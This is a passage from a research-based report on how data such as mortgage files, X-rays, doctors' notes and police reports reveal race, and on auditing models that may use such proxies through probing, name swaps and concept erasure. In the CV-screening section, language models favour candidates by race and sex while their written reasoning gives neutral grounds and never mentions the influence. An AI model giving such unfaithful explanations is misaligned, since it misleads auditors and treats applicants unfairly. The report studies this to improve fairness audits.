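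According to the text, the mortgage variables did better than ZIP areas, with a higher curve at nearly every cut-off. But the printed AUROC is 0.79 for the mortgage variables and 0.86 for ZIP areas. A curve that is higher almost everywhere should have more area beneath it, so the text and the printed AUROCs cannot both be right. The two numbers may have been swapped.

The mortgage data include characteristics of the applicant's neighbourhood, so the classifier could have relied partly on area, and the comparison is not between a ZIP code and data free of location. The ZIP result seems to come from the census populations of Boston's ZIP areas, which Gillis reweighted to match the high share of Black applicants in the mortgage data. Mortgage applicants may be spread across a city differently from residents overall.

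Gillis's results for other characteristics don't have this problem. The mortgage variables predicted whether an applicant was older than the median for the Boston area with an AUROC of 0.84, and whether they were married with an AUROC of 0.90. Postcodes are probably poor guides to age, so if a lender deletes dates of birth, the rest of its file may reveal more about applicants' ages than the postcode does.

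Gillis also removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race from a model that predicted default. The gap between white and non-white applicants' median predicted risk narrowed but did not disappear. Gillis attributes the remaining gap to combinations of variables that a check of one variable at a time would miss. That may be right, but the gap could also remain because the applicants' finances differ, and Gillis had to simulate the defaults because the data did not record them. Retraining the race classifier without those ten variables would have tested this explanation more directly.

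### X-rays, doctors' notes and heart scans

Some of the most accurate predictions of race come from data with no obvious connection to it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. Cheng and colleagues report that the AUROC for X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. An X-ray contains no name, address or list of diagnoses, so a person deciding which inputs to delete would have little reason to suspect that it could reveal race.

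Models can also predict patients' race from doctors' notes. Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied notes on patients in Boston and New York. According to Cheng and colleagues, the study's models distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 physicians who read the same notes could not identify patients' race. Having doctors read a hospital's notes therefore cannot establish that the notes contain no information about race.

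By contrast, Duffy and colleagues (2022) found in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* that their models could identify age and sex from heart ultrasound scans but could not reliably predict race. The accuracy of their race predictions depended on the mix of ages and sexes in the data.

Suppose, for example, that a dataset has equal numbers of Black and White patients, and that 70% of the Black patients but only 30% of the White patients are under 60. A classifier that can tell only whether a heart belongs to someone under 60 will guess race correctly 70% of the time. If the researchers balance the ages of the two groups, its accuracy will fall to 50%.

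Race can still be recovered with 70% accuracy in a hospital whose patients resemble those in the original dataset, whatever the reason. But the result would not carry over to a hospital where Black and White patients are equally old. The accuracy in X-rays may also depend on such differences between patients, which is worth checking before assuming that it would hold in a new hospital.

### Police reports with race removed

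In 2022 California passed a law on "race-blind charging", which requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a version of the police report that hides race. State rules require them to remove people's names, descriptions of skin colour, and explicit mentions of race or ethnicity.

Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested how well redacting police reports hides the race of the person arrested. They developed bc2, a program that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to find the narrative in a report and replace race-related details with neutral labels such as "Victim 3". The program goes further than the state requires by also removing addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, landmarks, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

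The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public records requests. They first used a second language model to look for details that bc2 should have removed, and a sample of human judgements to correct that model's errors. Among 1,067 reports, 3.3% still contained at least one detail that California requires prosecutors to remove, or 6.7% counting missed locations as well. An early version of bc2 had failed on 30%, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman.

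Removing every listed detail might still leave enough clues to guess a person's race. Walia and colleagues measured this using 1,445 reports, each involving one arrested person whose race the police had recorded. About 55% of these people were White, 36% were Black and 9% were from other groups. The language model Grok 4.3 scored each report's narrative from 0 to 100 on many possible clues, including names, neighbourhoods, religious practices, clothing, vehicles and pets. A high score meant that the clue suggested the person was not White.

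The researchers then trained logistic regressions to predict from these scores whether the person was White. To imitate redaction, they left out the scores for the details that each set of rules would remove. Prosecutors always know which county they work in, so the researchers calculated AUROC only from pairs of cases in the same county.

| Information available | AUROC within counties |
|---|---|
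| Full narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains after California's required redaction | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's wider redaction | 0.627 |
| Only the county's demographics, the alleged offences and the structure of the report | 0.529 |

If 0.529 is the score for the least information a prosecutor could have, California's rules remove about 41% of the racial signal in a full narrative, and bc2's rules remove about 66%. Walia and colleagues report that bc2 eliminates 43.1% of the signal that California's rules leave, which matches the drop from 0.702 to 0.627 divided by the drop from 0.702 to 0.529. With a baseline of 0.5, the score for guessing, the reduction would be about 37%.

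Deleting names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race therefore left more than half of the signal. The required redaction also left in addresses and neighbourhoods, which can reveal race much as a postcode does. Walia and colleagues recommend that California add locations and a wider range of physical descriptions to its list of required redactions. But they removed both together in their comparison, so it doesn't show how much locations alone contribute.

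The scores for redacted reports are approximate because Grok never read a redacted report in this test. It scored the clues in full narratives, where an explicit mention of race could have influenced how it scored other clues, such as clothing. That would make the signal left after redaction look stronger than it is. Simulating redaction by leaving out a score also assumes that redaction is perfect, which would make the signal look weaker. Many of the reports came from police departments that had already hidden some identifying details before release, so the original reports may have revealed more than 0.821 suggests.

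Walia and colleagues also converted each full narrative into 256 numbers that summarise its meaning, and trained a more flexible model on these numbers and the basic information in the last row of the table. Its AUROC was 0.673, lower than the 0.702 that the regression achieved even without names, skin colour or mentions of race. An auditor who used only this method would have underestimated how much the reports reveal. Walia and colleagues suggest that 1,445 reports were too few for the model to learn from.

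Some of the remaining clues are there for good reason. A victim's exact words may suggest someone's race through dialect, but a prosecutor may need them to understand what happened. The experiment did not test experienced prosecutors, who may be better or worse than a language model at guessing race from such clues.

### When other data reveal more than a postcode

The scores from these experiments are hard to compare, because the researchers predicted different groups and compared their results with different baselines.

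| Study | Data | Groups | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Health records | Six racial groups | Names and area: 0.893 | 0.907, averaged over groups |
| Gillis | Mortgage applications | Black applicants and all others | ZIP areas: 0.86 as printed | 0.79 as printed, though the text implies the reverse order |
| Gichoya and colleagues | X-rays | Self-reported race | Guessing: 0.5 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
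| Adam and colleagues | Doctors' notes | Black and White patients | Guessing: 0.5; physicians also failed | Up to 0.83 |
| Walia and colleagues | Police narratives | White people and all others | County and basic case details: 0.529 | 0.821 in full, 0.627 after bc2's redaction |

A study of only Black and White patients leaves out the small groups that Cheng and colleagues' forests mostly failed to identify. A baseline of 0.5 is also much easier to beat than one that already includes names and addresses.

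X-rays are the clearest case of data that reveal more about race than a postcode does. The lowest score for X-rays, 0.91, is above both figures that Gillis reported for Boston, where ZIP codes should do relatively well if the city is as segregated as those figures suggest. The best result for doctors' notes, 0.83, falls between the two Boston figures, so notes may reveal roughly as much as a ZIP code in such a city. How ordinary health records compare with postcodes is unknown, because Cheng and colleagues tested area only together with names.

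Data are most likely to reveal more about a protected characteristic than a postcode does when they differ between neighbours and each item is closely related to the characteristic. Training the classifier on many labelled examples also helps. The comparison depends heavily on the place, too. In County Durham, where nearly everyone is white, a surname could easily predict ethnicity better than a postcode, but in a highly segregated city even a long health record might not.

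Walia and colleagues compared cases only within a county, and a more direct test would compare people only within a postcode. A postcode gives the same prediction for everyone who lives in it, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. If a classifier that uses other data scores above 0.5 among these neighbours, those data contain information that the postcode does not. British postcodes are so small that many would contain nobody from a minority group, so a researcher would have to pool pairs of neighbours from thousands of postcodes.

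## Tests of whether models use the protected information they encode

Researchers with access to a trained model can look for ethnicity in its internal state as well as in its inputs. They usually do this by probing, which means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict ethnicity from that internal state. A successful probe shows that the model encodes ethnicity, but not that its decisions depend on it. To test that, researchers need to change the model or its inputs and measure the effect on its decisions.

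### Why a successful probe is not enough

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe how to probe a neural network that detects disease:

1. Train the network on X-rays. Its last layer multiplies each number in the layer before it by a weight, and adds up the results to make a prediction.
2. Freeze all the earlier layers, so that further training cannot change them.
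3. Replace the last layer with a new one, and train only this new layer to predict patients' race.
4. Measure how well it predicts the race of patients who were not in the training data.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues trained classifiers to predict race from X-rays, and also trained a probe to predict it from the internal state of a disease model. The probe worked even when race and disease were poorly correlated, and they concluded that such disease models risk relying on race for diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues reply that the probe has its own weights, and that the disease model's original last layer may combine the same internal values in a way that cancels race out.

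Suppose two pricing networks, M and N, turn each customer's file into the same two internal numbers. Network M charges £400 plus £50 per unit of either number. Network N charges £400 plus £80 per unit of the first number and £20 per unit of the second.

| Customer | First number | Second number | Price from M | Price from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, lower risk | 0 | 1 | £450 | £420 |
| Group B, lower risk | 1 | 0 | £450 | £480 |
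| Group A, higher risk | 1 | 2 | £550 | £520 |
| Group B, higher risk | 2 | 1 | £550 | £580 |

A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets −1 for everyone in group A and +1 for everyone in group B, so its AUROC is a perfect 1 for both networks. But M charges the two groups the same price for the same risk, while N charges group B £60 more. The probe cannot detect this difference because it lies in the last layer, which the probe replaces.

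A failed probe is more informative than a successful one. Like the probe, the model's last layer can only compute weighted sums, so if no weighted sum separates the groups, the prediction doesn't separate them either. Glocker and colleagues therefore consider a successful probe necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses race.

### Gaps between patients in X-ray models

Glocker and colleagues also examined whether differences in a disease model's errors came from the model or from the patients. They trained networks on two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which together contain about 310,000 scans. Earlier researchers had found that such models gave "no finding" to ill patients from underserved groups more often than to other ill patients.

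However, Black patients in CheXpert were also five to eight years younger on average than White and Asian patients, and fewer of them had pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and rates of disease, then measured the same models' errors again.

| Result | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, resampled | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, resampled |
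|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "no finding" results, Black patients | 23% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Wrong "no finding" results, White patients | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Effusions detected, Black patients | 71% | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| Effusions detected, White patients | 77% | 78% | 84% | 85% |

The gap in wrong "no finding" results disappeared in CheXpert and almost disappeared in MIMIC-CXR, so most of it came from the mix of patients. A second comparison supports this conclusion. Models trained on one collection and tested on the other had similar gaps to models trained and tested on a single collection, although the two collections have very different patients.

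The gap in detecting effusions hardly changed. That could mean the models use race, but Black and White patients may also differ in ways that the resampling did not match, such as the severity of their effusions. Resampling is a version of the conditional disparity from the insurance example and has the same limitation. It can rule out an explanation for a gap without showing what information the model uses.

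### Changing one input

A more direct test is to change a single input and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can change only the patient's race in an X-ray, but it is easy to change a name in a job application. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with language models that screened CVs:

1. Take a real CV, and make copies that differ only in the candidate's name, which signals race and sex.
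2. Ask the model whether to interview each candidate, with an instruction not to discriminate.
3. Repeat this for many CVs, and compare the interview rates for each kind of name.

Since the copies are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in interview rates must come from the name.

The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models whose internal states researchers can inspect. When the prompt contained little except the CV and the instructions, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture. The same models had gaps of up to 12 percentage points, despite the same instructions not to discriminate. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

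The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The employer description, taken from Meta's careers page, praised diversity, which could have caused the gaps. But gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks removed that praise.

Small changes to the task also had large effects on racial gaps. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tested only a short prompt could therefore pass a model that treats names differently once deployed.

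### Signals other than a name

The models still showed racial bias when the CVs had no names. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous CVs, saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, so location was roughly constant. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

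A college is a proxy much like a postcode, because it puts someone in a group with a known ethnic make-up. But Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or academic focus, so swapping colleges cannot by itself show that race caused the gap.

A test that swapped postcodes in an insurance application would have the same difficulty, because moving an applicant to another postcode changes the local crime rate, income and ethnic mix together. As in the college experiment, the auditor could choose pairs of postcodes with similar crime rates and incomes but different ethnic populations. Any difference in price would then be harder to explain without ethnicity, although the auditor could never match the postcodes on everything.

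Changing only one input can also underestimate a model's reliance on ethnicity. If a file contains both a surname and a postcode, the surname may still indicate the applicant's ethnicity after the auditor changes the postcode. The auditor would have to change both together to see the full effect.

### Whether written reasoning mentions the influence

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor who reads it may still miss discrimination. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the written justifications for cases where the interview rates differed significantly, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review the text.

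They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, which gave Black and female candidates interview rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 CVs, changing the name reversed the decision. The written reasoning never mentioned the candidate's race or sex in these cases, and gave neutral-sounding grounds instead. The prompts had told the models not to discriminate, which may have made such mentions less likely. Whatever the cause, reasoning that doesn't mention race is poor evidence that race had no influence.

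Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. Screening a CV doesn't require those steps, and it is easy to write a plausible justification for either decision.

### Removing a direction from the internal state

If a model is open, researchers can erase what a probe finds and see whether the decisions change. Language models often represent a concept as a direction, which is a fixed combination of internal numbers, such as "the first minus the second" in networks M and N. Karvonen and Marks removed the directions for race and gender as follows:

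1. Give the model texts that differ in the race they signal, and average its internal numbers for each group. Repeat this at every layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model processes a CV, move its internal state to the midpoint along u and leave everything else unchanged.

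If v is the list of internal numbers, the last step replaces it with:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. Karvonen and Marks made this change at every layer for every piece of text, and did the same for gender.

In the insurance example, the direction is the first number minus the second, and the midpoint is zero. The two lower-risk customers start at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both move to (0.5, 0.5). The higher-risk customers both move to (1.5, 1.5). Moving the customers distinguishes the two networks, which the probe could not do. Network M's prices are still £450 and £550, so they never depended on the direction. Network N's prices change to match them, which removes its £60 gap between groups.

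In the CV experiments, the removal reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all cases. In settings without bias, it changed the overall interview rate by at most 1.8%. The models lost some general ability, as measured by MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
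| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Setting the internal state's position along the direction to zero is simpler than moving it to the midpoint, but more disruptive. Zeroing worked for Mistral and Gemma-2, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks found the race direction using an artificial dataset in which names and explicit descriptions signalled race and colleges played no part. Removing that direction also greatly reduced the gap between candidates from different colleges. If the models had preferred Howard to Georgetown only because of, for example, Howard's reputation for engineering, removing a direction for race should have made little difference. This is the best evidence in the study that the models inferred race from a proxy and used it.

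Erasing the direction that separates Black-sounding from White-sounding names is not a conclusive test of whether a model uses race, because that direction may also carry information about class or region. The method also doesn't always transfer well. Nguyen and Tan (2025), cited by Karvonen and Marks, erased race-related information from two smaller models, but bias fell by only about half, and the correction worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

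### Strongly encoded but little used

Some characteristics are easy to read from a model's internal state but hardly affect its predictions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this for 24 patient characteristics, using 230,697 X-rays and six image models whose original training data did not include those X-rays. For each characteristic, they:

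1. trained a classifier to detect a medical finding, such as an enlarged heart, from the model's internal numbers
2. used a regression to predict each internal number from the characteristic, and subtracted the prediction
3. trained a new classifier on what remained
4. recorded how far the AUROC for the finding had fallen.

| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it from the internal state | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
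|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the 24 characteristics to predict, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to predict, but mattered at least 12 times as much as race. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the patients' records best explained these differences, accounting for about half of the variation. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a model gains from a substitute for a missing attribute only if the attribute helps to predict the outcome.

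However, the experiment doesn't fully test whether the original classifier used the characteristic, because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, and it could replace the lost information with other features. A small fall in AUROC shows that a good classifier doesn't need the characteristic, but the original classifier may still have relied on it. AUROC for a whole population can also stay the same while predictions for one group become too high and those for another too low.

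The models worked better for some racial groups than for others, even though removing race lowered their AUROC only slightly. The AUROC for findings differed between groups by 0.069 on average, about 46 times the fall from removing race. Kim and colleagues attribute those gaps to differences in how common each finding was in each group. However, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that encoding protected characteristics leads to fairness gaps, and *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes measuring the correlation between the two. In Kim and colleagues' data, one of the two models most affected by removing race had the smallest racial gap, and the model least affected had one of the largest. There are too few models for these results to settle whether encoding causes the gaps.

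### How information survives removal

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the characteristics were still encoded after the removal. A small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining numbers with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. Both scores are higher than those of the simpler probes before the removal.

This is possible because the method removes only what a weighted sum can detect. Suppose an internal number is 0 for everyone in group A, but −1 for half of group B and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction to remove. But a later layer that can square the number will get 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, which reveals each person's group.

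A final layer that only computes a weighted sum cannot use information in this form, but a language model has many layers after most of the places where a researcher might intervene, and those layers can compute squares and other combinations. The model can also infer race again from a name or college elsewhere in the text, so there is good reason to intervene at every layer and every piece of text, as Karvonen and Marks did.

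Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five characteristics using a method that can also remove curved patterns. They compared the results with the effect of removing random directions, which shows how much damage any removal does. Heart failure and age still mattered most and sex and race least, but race and sex now had a small effect that the simpler method had not detected.

### Training with and without the attribute

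Researchers who cannot inspect a model's internals may be able to compare versions trained with and without a protected attribute. If the results hardly differ, the attribute may be irrelevant to the task, or the other inputs may substitute for it almost completely.

An experiment on Facebook's advertising tools illustrates replacement. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. Facebook agreed in March 2019, as part of settling a housing discrimination lawsuit, to offer a different version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. This version did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or the "interested in" field.

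Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They used public voter records to make lists of 10,000 people of known sex, age or race, and gave each list to both tools. They then ran the same advertisement to both resulting audiences, and Facebook reported the sex and age of the people who saw it.

| List given to Facebook | Result | With protected attributes | Without them |
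|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women among people who saw the advertisement | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men only | Men among people who saw the advertisement | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Black voters only | Black and white voters included in the audience | 61.0% and 16.0% | 62.3% and 12.3% |
| White voters only | Black and white voters included in the audience | 16.9% and 42.0% | 10.4% and 35.8% |

Deleting gender reduced the share of women by only about 5 points. The results for age were similar. Given a list of people aged 18 to 24, both tools produced an audience with an average age of about 22.

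Facebook did not report race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues took lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters in North Carolina and estimated how many people from each list were in each audience. In the figures above, deleting the attributes did not reduce the racial skew, though in 20 repetitions with different voters the skew was slightly smaller without them. Most people in the audiences were not on either list, and the researchers call the race results suggestive rather than conclusive.

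They also acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They uploaded possible email addresses for Facebook employees, 11,000 of which matched real users, and advertised jobs to the audience that Special Ad Audiences built from them. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the advertisement, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

Some of the skew came from how Facebook chose who saw each advertisement. A list that was half men led to an audience of about 70% men, and when the researchers advertised different jobs to the same audience, Facebook showed the supermarket jobs mostly to women and the jobs in artificial intelligence mostly to men. Facebook's choices don't explain why the two tools gave such similar results, because the comparison used the same advertisement for both.

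The experiment was also an extreme case. A list of randomly chosen women differs from the general population mainly in sex, so the tool had to infer sex to find similar people. Users' online behaviour evidently contained enough information to do this. A protected attribute may matter much less to a lender's model, which predicts whether people will repay.

### Reconstructing race in mortgage lending

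*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines how much American lenders' models would gain from reconstructing race. It compares a logistic regression, the traditional method, with a random forest, neither of which received the borrower's race. According to the researchers' VoxEU article, switching to the random forest lowered the predicted risk for about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

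There are two possible reasons. The random forest can fit more complicated relations between default and permitted inputs such as income, and these may disadvantage some groups even if race has no effect, which Fuster and colleagues call flexibility. Alternatively, it may combine the permitted inputs into a substitute for race, which they call triangulation. A flexible model can do this even when no single input is correlated with race. For example, if members of one group more often have either very low or very high values of some input, a curve can pick them out where a straight line cannot.

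To separate the two, they used 9.4 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013, and predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They then improved the traditional model in two steps. The AUROC figures come from Fuster and colleagues' 2020 presentation of the study:

1. The logistic regression without race scored 0.8569.
2. Adding race raised this to 0.8573.
3. Switching to a random forest that also had race raised it to 0.8641.

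The total gain is 0.0072, and adding race to the simpler model accounts for 0.0004 of it, or about 6%. If triangulation were the main advantage of the random forest, this step should have produced most of the gain. The result is similar when race is added last. The random forest scored 0.8634 without race, and adding race raised the score by 0.0007, about 10% of the total gain.

The presentation also has a finer split, with a separate step in the first order that lets the effect of race vary with the other inputs.

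| Measure of accuracy | Share of the gain from race, added first | Share of the gain from race, added last |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| R² (share of variation explained) | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Precision | 31.5% | 5.9% |

Race's share is small and fairly stable for AUROC and R², but for precision it depends heavily on the order. A backup slide that leaves out the extra step gives 7.9% and 22.8% for precision instead. The earlier VoxEU article put race's share below 10% on all three measures, which is too definite given the later figures for precision.

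The other inputs revealed race only partly, so they probably don't explain why adding it made little difference. The random forest could predict from them whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic with an AUROC of only 0.753, and the logistic regression reached 0.748. In the Facebook experiment, by contrast, sex was essential to the task, and the remaining data largely replaced it.

These percentages are shares of the gain in accuracy, not of the change in the gap between groups. Fewer than 1% of the borrowers defaulted, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were a minority of the sample, so a change that mattered a great deal to them could have a small effect on overall accuracy. The result also depends on the inputs, which included each borrower's state but not their ZIP code. A lender that used smaller areas could probably infer race more accurately.

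A more flexible model can widen gaps between groups without triangulation, which means inferring race from other variables. In Fuster and colleagues' simulation of a competitive mortgage market, the random forest increased the gap between the average interest rates of Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers from about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. It also raised the share of Black applicants who could get a mortgage from 77.7% to 79.3%. If flexibility caused these changes, a rule against reconstructing race would leave most of them in place.

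Leaving out a protected attribute doesn't always harm the disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose algorithm excluded race and gender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, which suggests that the platform had treated them more favourably than their risk justified. This can happen when the other inputs only partly reveal group membership, as when the insurer undercharged members of group B in cheaper postcodes.

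### Erasing a concept and deleting a postcode

Deleting a postcode column removes everything the postcode indicates, including local theft rates that an insurer may have good reason to use. Erasing an ethnicity direction is meant to remove only the information that stands in for ethnicity. This can work only if the model's internal state represents that information separately from legitimate information such as theft rates.

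If postcode is the only input, erasing ethnicity from a network's internal states also erases its information about theft. For example, the insurer's model that charged £440 in cheaper postcodes and £530 in more expensive ones has only two possible internal states, so the direction that separates the ethnic groups is the same as the one that separates the postcodes. Moving everyone to the midpoint between the ethnic groups would give every customer a price of £476, as if the insurer had deleted the postcode column. With more inputs, the network could represent theft and ethnicity along different directions, and erasing one would do less damage to the other.

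Developers normally retrain a model after deleting a column, so the remaining inputs can take its place, as they did in the Facebook tool. Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal state while it was running and did not retrain it, so the later layers could not adjust. If developers erased a direction and then continued training, the model could form a new pattern that had the same effect.

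Anyone who can see the list of inputs can confirm that a column has been removed, but checking an erasure takes more work. Researchers need to probe the remaining numbers with a flexible classifier, because a simple one would have missed the information that survived in Kim and colleagues' X-ray models. They then need to repeat the tests on decisions.

Erasure also requires examples from each group to find the direction. Kim and colleagues' method needs every patient's recorded race, but Karvonen and Marks used artificial texts. An auditor could therefore test an open language model without knowing any real applicant's ethnicity. The same approach might work on an insurer's network that receives names, but only if the insurer gives the auditor access to the network itself. Auditors outside the company can usually only request quotes, change the address and compare the prices.

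## Audits of insurance prices that compare areas

Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and consumer problems, ran an audit of this kind in summer 2021. It commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics to request car insurance quotes online for six invented customers in eight English postcodes. According to Citizens Advice, most details, including the customer's job and claims record, were the same across the 649 "mystery shops".

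In postcodes where more than half of residents were people of colour, quotes were at least £282.81 a year higher than in mostly white postcodes. The charity considers this figure a conservative estimate of what it calls an "ethnicity penalty".

Changing the area made a significant difference to the price, but *Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs* quotes the charity's report as finding no statistically significant price differences between customers with different names. The study had only 13 or 14 quotes for each combination of persona and postcode, so it could have missed a small effect. But the result fits the charity's interpretation that everyone in an expensive postcode pays the higher price, whatever their ethnicity.

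Citizens Advice also looked at crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density, and concluded that they could not account for the gap. In one low-crime area where most residents were people of colour, the average quote was more than double that in a largely white area with much more crime. This is good evidence that crime is not the only explanation. But eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of four risk factors from that of ethnicity. A regression on eight average prices would have to estimate six numbers, an intercept and a coefficient for each of the five characteristics, so it would fit almost any set of prices fairly well.

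Using invented customers can also distort quotes. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, discussing a similar BBC investigation, points out that insurers may check addresses against the electoral roll or Experian's records. An invented customer who doesn't match could look like a fraudster and get a higher price. That would probably raise quotes in every postcode, though, so it could explain the gap only if insurers raised prices more for mismatches in some areas than in others.

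### What people in debt paid

Citizens Advice had another source that did record each person's ethnicity. People who ask the charity for help with debt fill in a detailed budget, including what they spend on car insurance. The charity compared these amounts in 2022 and repeated the comparison twice.

| Data | Clients | Extra paid by people of colour, per year | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in 2021 | About 18,000 | £250 | Gender, age, income |
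| Clients in 2022 | About 15,000 | £249 | Gender, age, income |
| 2024 update | 20,495 | £307 | Gender, age, income, disability |

A later Citizens Advice document, *What to do about discriminatory pricing*, gives the first sample as 25,140. *Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023) estimated from the 2022 data that Black clients paid £297 more than white clients, clients of mixed ethnicity £225 more and Asian clients £215 more.

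These gaps are between people rather than areas, but the charity did not adjust for clients' cars, claims records or addresses. In Hann and colleagues' regression, ethnicity, age, gender and income together explained only 20% of the variation in what clients paid. The clients were also poorer than most drivers, with an average income of just under £18,000.

The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. The industry also stressed that Citizens Advice had described its research as exploratory and unable to identify the cause, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty*. Both points are correct, but neither rules out the use of a proxy for ethnicity. Only the insurers had the data needed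 to test their claim that prices follow risk.

### Six million policies

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, already held such data from an earlier review of pricing. In December 2025 it published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, an analysis by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. The records came from insurers with 57% of the motor market and covered policies from 2019 to early 2024. The researchers removed cancelled policies, duplicates, records from outside England and Wales, and records without a usable forecast of claims, which left 6.1 million of the original 12.6 million records.

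None of the records included the customer's ethnicity. The researchers matched each postcode to its lower layer super output area and took the area's ethnic mix from the 2021 census. They combined Asian, Black, Mixed and Other residents into one minority share, because many areas had too few people in each group for separate estimates. The minority share was below 48.5% in 90% of areas, so areas like those where Citizens Advice found the penalty are unusual.

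Average premiums were higher in areas where minorities made up a larger share of residents. In Luton, where that share is 43%, the average premium was £627 and the unadjusted gap was almost £300. Expected claims costs also rose with the minority share. These are insurers' own forecasts of what they will pay in claims on each policy, based on details of the driver, the car and the area.

To compare policies with similar forecasts, the researchers fitted this model, whose coefficients appear in Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity*:

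log P = a + 0.832 log C + 0.178m + other factors + u + e

Here P is the premium including tax, C is the expected claims cost, and m is the area's minority share, from 0 to 1. The other factors are the customer's age group, whether the area is urban, how long the customer has held the policy, whether it renews automatically, and the combination of insurer and policy type. u is the area's difference from the average for reasons the data don't cover, and e is the remaining unexplained difference for each policy. The model explains about 83% of the variation in log premiums.

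Because the model uses logarithms, its coefficients describe percentage differences. An area with twice the expected claims cost would have premiums about 78% higher. An area with only minority residents would have premiums about 19% higher than one with only white residents and the same expected claims and other factors (e^0.178 = 1.195).

### How much of the gap remains

The FCA reports that only £28 of the premium for Luton remains unexplained, but the regression coefficient implies a larger amount. The last column below shows the coefficient applied to each city's average premium.

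| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained, as published | Unexplained, from the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | £4 |
| Milton Keynes | 19% | £455 | £12 | £15 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | £20 |
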